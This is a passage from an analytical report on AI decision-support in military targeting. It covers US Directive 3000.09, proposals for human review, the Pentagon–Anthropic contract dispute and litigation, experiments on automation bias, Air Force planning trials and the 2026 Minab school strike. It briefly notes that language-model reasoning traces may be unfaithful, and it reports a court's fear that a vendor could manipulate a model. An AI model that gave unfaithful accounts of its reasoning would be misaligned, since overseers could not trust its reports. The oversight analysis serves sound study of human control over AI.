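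If the reports are accurate, the conclusion about precautions is strong, because spending 20 seconds on a target is not doing everything feasible when there is no need to hurry. The claim about certainty needs more support. Any long campaign will include wrong targets, whether people or software pick them, and knowing that some percentage of attacks will be mistaken is different from knowing which ones. Criminal courts usually require intent or knowledge about the particular attack being tried. A known error rate is better evidence of how much checking each target needed than of that intent or knowledge.

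### Directive 3000.09 covers weapons

The main American policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and varies with the weapon, the setting and the function. Human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

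The directive backs this phrase with procedures. Developers must test covered weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must also approve certain weapons before development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases.

The attack on the shed shows what these rules do not cover. If the commander chooses ordinary artillery, the directive does not apply, because it excludes unguided munitions. If the commander chooses a guided missile, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous, meaning that it engages only targets a person has selected. The Pentagon then has to show that the missile will hit the shed the operator picked, but not that the operator had good reason to pick it, because the software that informed that choice is not a weapon system.

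Whether the directive applies depends partly on where the software runs. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify possible targets and cue them to the operator. An image model built into a drone's targeting system can therefore fall under the directive, while the same model running in a headquarters does not. This difference is hard to justify to the people in the village, who could be killed because of a false label in either case.

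### Proposals to close the gap

In a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame this gap on a "flawed presumption" that advisory systems preserve human judgement because a person still gives the order. They argue that the software structures the decision before that person enters it. They would extend the directive to any AI that generates targets or recommends lethal force, with four requirements:

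- The chain of command designates one accountable person for each engagement.
- Operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
- The system keeps logs and a readable record of its reasoning, so that others can audit its output.
- Lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

The requirement to name one person takes little effort to meet and answers part of the argument from responsibility. But if that person has no power over the system, the requirement could also make them an official crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures. Careful review at each stage takes more time, and the amount depends on what counts as a target. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 12 nominations in the valley takes two hours. Reviewing all 49 marks takes about eight hours, and reviewing the 209 marks that a lower threshold produces would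 take nearly 35. A commander under pressure to keep review short could raise the threshold, and so miss more rocket stores. The rule would work better with a definition of a target that starts at nomination and a separate check on samples of what the software left out.

Readable reasoning is also harder to get from some software. A language model can write out steps, but those steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, and an image model that marks a shed writes none. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly anticipate this problem, as they want purchasing rules to require faithful reasoning traces and to make suppliers declare the limits of what anyone can interpret.

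The legal review would draw on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It is debatable whether software that only makes recommendations counts as a "method", so an explicit order would settle the matter for American forces. The memo's other recommendations cover research on reliability and security, acquisition standards, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want more money for testing now, before the Pentagon finishes a standard framework for assessing AI models, which Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for 2026.

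Amoroso and colleagues start from the debate on weapons. They assign humans three roles there: catching failures, answering for the result, and making sure that a moral agent takes the decision. The first role looks redundant when a person must approve every attack, but they think it matters most for decision support, because a person without time or standing to object catches nothing. The remedy they propose is "extended meaningful human control". They adapt it from the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which people must be able to judge whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets and to intervene. For decision support, people must be in a position to do four things:

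- assess whether the system's perceptions are true
- form considered, well-informed judgements about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter the information and advice

Three measures are meant to make this possible. Designers should build interfaces around human limits, for example by slowing the process down for high-stakes decisions. Commanders should define who is responsible for what, from design to operation. Training should teach "reflective skepticism" rather than just how to operate the system. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty, but they think national manuals are a more realistic start because disarmament talks are going badly.

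Their test is hardest to meet when time is short. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI in early warning hope it will give leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that officers must first check whether the alarm is false, which can use up the time gained. This objection holds only if an AI alarm takes longer to check than a conventional one, since officers must check both. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner but its alarm takes five minutes longer to check, leaders lose two minutes. Longer checks are plausible because machine learning is opaque, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so the burden of proof should fall on those who promise extra time.

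One argument for leaving decision support under the general targeting rules is that they already apply to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever tools they use, so commanders cannot escape them by blaming software. A special regime would also need a definition of AI that settles whether it covers, for example, a spreadsheet that ranks targets. It might impose extra checks on good software but not on human analysts with worse records. In talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has long argued that existing law is adequate.

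This case is strong against a new legal standard for the attack itself, but weaker against rules on preparation. Compliance with Article 57 depends on what people did with the time and information they had, which is often hard for outsiders to assess because targeting files are secret. The article does not explicitly require anyone to measure error rates, show near misses or give an officer more than ninety seconds. Much of what Rosen and Anderson-Samways, and Amoroso and colleagues, propose would leave the duty to verify unchanged and give people the means to carry it out.

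### Which texts bind

The American rules moved towards faster adoption in 2026. On 9 January the Pentagon, also now called the Department of War, issued a memo setting out an AI strategy for the whole force, headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Its section on "responsible AI" orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

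That power is a problem for the proposal to extend Directive 3000.09, because a directive is not a statute. On its face, the board could waive the new duties if they delayed a system. Congress has so far mostly required information. It requires notice of waivers and of changes to the directive, as well as annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. A duty to review AI-generated targets would be safer in an act of Congress.

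Britain has a broader policy. Its defence ministry adopted five ethical principles in 2022, including "human-centricity" and responsibility, and in November 2024 issued JSP 936, an internal rulebook for all defence uses of AI. NATO's 2021 principles include accountability, traceability and "governability", which includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so these principles now apply to software that its headquarters uses.

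The Red Cross wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. It takes a softer line on decision support tools, which it says should help people make the judgements the law requires of them but should not replace those people. The UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its lifecycle. A 2023 political declaration, which the United States drafted and dozens of states joined, expressly includes decision support and calls for training against automation bias.

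Support for such declarations has weakened. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023 that both the United States and China endorsed. China did not endorse the text agreed in Seoul in 2024, and in February 2026 both countries declined to join the A Coruña text, which 35 of the 85 attending countries supported. China's 2021 position paper calls for weapon systems to remain under human control, and in November 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the paper nor the agreement specifies what an officer must do with a list of recommended targets.

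| Text | Does it cover software that only advises? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes, through its users' duties | Binds member states; core duties bind all states as custom |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Yes, on assessing AI models | Binds as statute |
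| US AI strategy, 2026 | Yes | Binds Pentagon officials |
| UK rulebook, JSP 936 | Yes | Binds the defence ministry as internal policy |
| NATO principles | Yes | Political commitment |
| Red Cross positions | Yes, in general terms | Advice to states |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Yes, in general terms | Recommendation |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Yes, expressly | Political commitment |
| REAIM texts | Yes, in general terms | Political commitment |
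| China's position paper, 2021 | Its demand for human control concerns weapons | Statement of policy |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit military use through its contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every remaining restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

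Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet do these things reliably and that the company knew its models' failure modes. Hegseth answered at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Both positions have some merit. A manufacturer may know about faults that a buyer has not found, but elected governments, not private companies, answer for how a country fights.

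The disputed terms mattered less for decision support than the argument over them suggests. The restriction on autonomous warfare did not cover a commander who used Claude's advice and then approved a strike. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. An "any lawful use" clause leaves existing law as the outer limit, which for a target nomination means the duty to verify the target as far as feasible.

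Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label under two statutes. That led to two court cases, in which judges have reached opposite results.

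In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, and the government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Her final ruling on 27 August held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was left arguing only that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

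The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more deferential. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of its judges asked at a hearing in May whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all. On 25 September the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security functions. Neither court ruled on how much human judgement an attack requires.

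On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

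## Can people catch and correct a wrong recommendation?

The duty to verify a target makes sense only if people who check recommendations can find the mistakes in them. The argument from correctability depends on the same assumption. In full, it has five steps:

1. Every system that recommends targets or plans is sometimes wrong.
2. A person who reviews its recommendations is sometimes wrong too, but partly about different cases, because the person has other information or reasons in another way.
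3. The person will therefore notice some of the system's errors.
4. An error does no harm if the person can stop the action before it takes effect.
5. A force that reviews recommendations will therefore make fewer mistakes than one that acts on them directly.

Step 1 is a safe assumption. Whether steps 2 and 4 hold depends on how a headquarters organizes its work. An analyst who sees only the system's evidence may repeat the system's mistakes, and a commander who hears of an error after the shells have landed cannot correct it. Even if the other steps hold, step 5 does not follow, because a reviewer can also reject good advice.

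### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Two kinds of error remain after review. Wrong recommendations that slip through make up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total, and correct ones that the reviewer threw out make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

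*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without review the rate is simply *e*. Review lowers it only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*,

which means that the reviewer removes more errors than they add.

The analyst who removed four of the five barns and one of the seven rocket stores from the valley list had a *d* of 80 per cent and an *f* of 14 per cent. This greatly improved the list because five of its 12 entries were wrong to begin with. If only one entry in ten had been wrong, an analyst with the same *d* and *f* would have raised the error rate from 10 to about 15 per cent.

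The table shows what happens to 1,000 nominations under four combinations of system and reviewer.

| System's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Good advice overruled (*f*) | Wrong nominations left | Right nominations lost | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 10 | about 20 | 2.96% |
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 14 | about 20 | 3.36% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 10 | about 5 | 1.49% |

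The reviewer in the first two rows is equally good in both, but reduces errors with the weaker system and increases them with the better one. This reviewer breaks even when the system errs about 3.8 per cent of the time. If the system errs 2 per cent of the time, someone who overrules 2 per cent of good advice would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors to avoid adding more errors than they remove. Overruling good advice less often is an easier way to improve results, as in the last row.

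If a system never erred, every rejection would be a mistake. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* describes something like this in an experiment at the Army's research laboratory. A reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random rejects 10 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, so *d* and *f* are both 10 per cent. That improves results only if the system is wrong more than half the time. If the system is usually right, adding a reviewer helps only when that person has some way of telling good advice from bad.

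In some tasks people do better not to intervene. In an essay for Perry World House, Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the aircraft's climb angle, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. In its manual, the Navy tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" and monitor the launch closely. Kahn thinks relying on a human in the loop as a general safeguard creates "a false sense of security".

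### When one mistake is worse than the other

The formula counts a strike on a family and a missed rocket store as one error each, and few commanders would accept that. With *C* for the harm of attacking civilians and *M* for the harm of missing a real target, as in the example of the white van, review is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *C* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*.

In the second row of the table, the reviewer prevents ten wrongful strikes but causes about 20 real targets to be missed. Keeping the reviewer is still the better choice if a wrongful strike is more than about twice as bad as a missed target. Of the two officers who disagreed about the van, one judged a wrongful strike to be four times as bad and the other nine times, so both would keep the reviewer.

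Rejecting a nomination may also do less harm than it seems. If the shed is still there tomorrow, the staff can gather more evidence and nominate it again, but they can't undo an attack. This is a stronger reason to review nominations of buildings than nominations of launchers that are about to fire.

A wrong refusal to fire can also be worse than a wrong shot. When a ship's crew is shooting at incoming missiles over empty sea, a wrong shot may only waste an interceptor, while a wrong refusal may sink the ship. Even the reviewer in the first row, who removes 50 wrong shots and adds 18 wrong refusals, would do more harm than good if a wrong refusal were over 2.8 times as bad as a wrong shot. A force deciding whether to have people check a system therefore needs to know which errors the system makes and how much harm each one does, as well as its error rate.

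### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias lowers *d*, and algorithm aversion raises *f*. Both have contributed to deaths.

In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification functions of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give this as an example of the opposite mistake. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

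Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, such as a false label on the shed. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The commander who never hears of the store that the image model missed could make an error of omission. The formula does not cover such errors, because *e* describes only the recommendations the system makes.

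The two rates are also connected to the quality of the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely, so *d* may fall as the software improves. If better software cuts *e* from 10 to 2 per cent and the reviewer's *d* slips from 50 to 30 per cent, the force moves from the first row of the table to the third. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but review now adds more mistakes than it removes.

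### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on military advice in 2022, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each.

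In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Participants also learned whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training for the task or was still undergoing it.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time when they received AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

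The curve is real but small, and a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, since a decision aid is meant to help people correct wrong answers. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so most of them had good reason to consider advice. They responded sensibly to their own scores. Those with no correct practice answers changed their minds more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

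In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they examined rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong but participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human made no significant difference.

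This is encouraging, because officers should care more about a system's test record than about what kind of thing it is. It is less clear why the cadets differed from the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but they do not claim to have proved it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited from a required course volunteered. Those who did were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference between the groups. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had already made millions of people familiar with AI that is fluent but sometimes wrong.

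On a rough calculation, cadets caught about 70 per cent of the machine's errors (*d*), not the nearly 92 per cent that the figure of 8.3 per cent suggests. With only two possible answers, a cadet who misidentifies an aircraft when the machine does too has made the same mistake, and will see the advice as confirmation. If cadets were wrong on their own about 23 per cent of the time, as in practice, then roughly another 23 per cent of the machine's errors went uncorrected because the cadets shared them.

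Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of cases in both groups. This is probably not a value for *f*, which would be alarming if it were that high. They define aversion as failing to follow correct advice, but they measure it by whether people switched their answers. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about four in nine of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524 cases. The reported rate is based on 516, so it seems to include nearly every case in which a cadet received AI advice in those rounds, including the many where the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

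### Approving strikes

The Israeli experiments that found algorithm aversion used a more realistic task. For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system. Israeli military personnel then used the replica to decide on simulated strikes. The researchers planned to test whether people defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

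Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He thinks legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also calls this a single study with clear limitations.

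The study is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about whether they catch its errors. An officer who approved every strike would show no special trust in AI, but would stop none of its wrong recommendations. A lower approval rate for AI nominations is good if they are worse than the human ones and harmful if they are better, so the difference in approval rates is not enough to calculate *d* or *f*.

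The same difficulty affects the result on explanations. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. An explanation raises *d* if it lets an officer see that the trucks came only at harvest time, but if it only makes the file look thorough, the officer may approve a strike on a barn with more confidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias in which the most effective designs made people examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust. An army that adds explanations to its screens should therefore test them with wrong nominations as well as right ones.

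### Labels on a video

The Australian experiments tested a faster decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed officer cadets filmed scenes on a computer. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away and clicked a mouse to shoot. A stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). Some clips had a correct label in the style of image-recognition software, some had an incorrect label, and some had no label. The right decision was to shoot if the object was a weapon and hold fire otherwise.

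In August 2024, the labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets. The team suspected that these cadets had seen the clips too clearly to need the labels, so in September the team darkened and blurred the clips for 27 other cadets, but the labels still had no significant effect.

Help could have improved the cadets' decisions. Using a model, the team estimates that in the clear clips they decided correctly 94 per cent of the time when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when the same stranger held a camera. This means they shot the stranger with the camera about two-thirds of the time. In the blurred clips, correct decisions about the camera fell to 20 per cent. The team thinks the camera's unusual shape confused people.

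These results do not rule out an effect of labels. Each scene produced only 162 decisions, six from each of 27 cadets, which is too few to detect a modest effect. For a rifle in one blurred scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The statistical model also estimated one average effect for the labels in each scene, which could hide a benefit that occurred with cameras but not with rifles. The briefing warned the cadets that labels might be incorrect, which may have led them to trust their own eyes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

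### Checking machine-made plans

A plan can fail in more places than a label for a single object, because it has many parts. The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, in summer 2025, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets.

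Major General Robert Claude said that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

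TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out that the official account was more favourable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". It also says that in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true if people also often make bad plans when rushed.

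The third trial supports that reading. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Air Force figures showing that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made in about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations (confident output with no basis). Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast to the subtle errors in earlier tests.

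The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The trial was also a weak test of the one kind of error that Claude had described, because it did not fully include weather. Organisers added some weather effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. Even so, a lead of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and the best tool was probably much better than the staff at quickly producing a first set of plans.

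That makes human review harder to justify on accuracy alone. If 3 per cent of plans are flawed and officers reject 2 per cent of the good ones, they must catch about 65 per cent of the flawed plans just to reject as many flawed plans as good ones. Nobody has published how many flawed plans the officers caught. Officers who produce viable plans only half the time may struggle to spot a wrong sensor in someone else's plan, though checking a plan is usually easier than writing one.

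Planning has one advantage over target nomination. If the software offers ten plans and an officer wrongly rejects a good one, others remain. Officers can therefore be strict, and *f* matters much less than *d*. But they cannot read every plan. Two suppliers in the second trial each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, the solutions to one problem would take five hours to check. In practice, other software has to choose which plans an officer sees, and its errors need checking too.

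The trials continued in 2026 but did not settle whether people can catch and correct a wrong recommendation. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a September trial in which researchers measured the operators' workload, but it gives no error rates. A lighter workload could mean that officers had more attention for checking recommendations or that they were checking less.

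### Why the findings differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn recorded whether participants changed their answers, the Israeli team compared approvals of AI and human nominations, and the Australian team scored decisions to shoot. A person could show "aversion" on one measure and "bias" on another, for example by approving fewer AI nominations than human ones but still missing most of the AI's mistakes.

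How much people rely on advice also depends on how much they can see for themselves. The public could barely tell the aircraft apart, so relying on an adviser was reasonable. The Australian cadets watched a person produce an object and mostly relied on their own eyes, even when their eyes misled them. A commander deciding about the shed is closer to the public's position, since nobody at headquarters can see inside it. High stakes probably make people rely less on AI, as the Israeli personnel became more reluctant to trust it when more civilians were at risk.

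Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in civilian work in a 2024 meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. This fits the formula, because a strong AI makes few errors for the person to catch and gives a lot of good advice that the person might overrule. However, the average covers tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and reading medical scans, and in many of them the person had no information that the AI lacked.

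The aircraft experiments make human review look more effective than it would be in military service, because half of the advice was wrong. At that rate, review helps whenever *d* is greater than *f*. No army would knowingly field a system that was wrong so often. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, reviewers need to stay alert through 49 good ones, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that many will not. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to act without a prompt.

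A survey lasting about 12 minutes also leaves out fatigue, pressure from a commander waiting for an answer, and the effect of years of use on a reviewer's own skill. Its online participants don't have to face the family of someone killed by mistake or explain to a superior why a target got away. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and analysts' fatigue together led to the hurried checks reported from Gaza.

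But surveys also remove things that help people catch errors. A participant with seven seconds cannot request another drone flight, phone a patrol or consult a colleague who knows the area. The experiments mostly show how people respond to advice when they can only accept or reject it. They are weak evidence, either way, about whether reviewers at a headquarters with better means of checking would catch and correct a wrong recommendation.

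### What effective review needs

Reviewers most obviously need time to catch a wrong recommendation, and faster software can use up all of it. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that generates 50 in a day. Reviewing 50 nominations would fill an analyst's whole working day, leaving no extra time for difficult cases. A commander who wants real review must either assign more analysts or limit the number of nominations. Otherwise, the time for each target shrinks until the analyst can only look at the score.

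More time helps little without independent information. Suppose ten of 100 nominations are barns, wrongly flagged because farmers' trucks visited them at night. An analyst who replays the video the system used might catch two of them. An analyst who can also telephone someone who knows that the harvest has begun might catch eight. With *f* at 2 per cent in both cases, the final error rate is 9.8 per cent for the first analyst and 3.8 per cent for the second, compared with 10 per cent without review. The extra evidence makes this difference even if the two analysts are equally careful.

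Software can supply some of that evidence. Palantir offers a check that searches the area around a proposed target for entries on the No Strike List, a global list of civilian facilities, and on other lists that the commander chooses. Because the No Strike List does not come from the drone video, it can expose an error that the video caused. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* notes that the list's data can be out of date, and it will not show a family that moved into the shed last night. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that biases can arise in the tool, in its user and in the interaction between them. A second system trained on the same pictures may therefore have the same bias as the first and repeat its mistake.

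Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes are the organisation's, not the operator's. Training the operator to resist automation bias would then achieve little. Officers can also lose the authority to refuse in practice, if they have to justify every refusal in writing but can approve a strike with one click. Making both decisions equally easy to record would remove that pressure, and asking for more evidence should be just as easy.

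To learn whether reviewers use this authority well, a force has to measure both *d* and *f*. It can estimate *f* by continuing to watch a sample of the buildings that reviewers rejected. To estimate *d*, it can put known false nominations into a training queue and count how many the reviewers stop. Airports test security staff similarly, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Such tests would also show whether reviewers become less alert as the system improves, which a force cannot learn from the number of strikes they approve.

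Finally, someone must still be able to stop the strike. If the commander approves artillery fire on the shed, it can only be stopped before the guns fire, because a crew cannot recall a shell. If the commander chooses the armed drone after dark, people may enter the shed in the hours between approval and attack, and a check at noon would miss them. Somebody has to keep watching the shed, with a working line to the drone's crew and permission to call off the strike without first reaching the commander.

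## What happened when armed forces used these systems in war?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. US forces used the Maven Smart System in that campaign, and people had reviewed the target before commanders approved it. Most public information about the attack comes from anonymous officials, so it is less certain than experimental results. But it covers conditions the experiments left out, such as old records, a deadline and senior officers who wanted targets quickly.

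### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In images from 2016, a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance. American records continued to list the building as a naval facility.

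In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes to the building in Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Minab was probably not an isolated case, since some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was ten or twenty years old.

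People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials said at the time that they did not know why nobody had double-checked the data. Sources later told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

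The New Arab adds that the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is less clear whether an alert was attached to the school's entry or the alerts covered the Iranian list in general. The difference matters because a commander can more easily disregard a general caution about hundreds of entries than a warning about one building.

Former military leaders told the news site Semafor that the Guard compound would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). CENTCOM keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite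 images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

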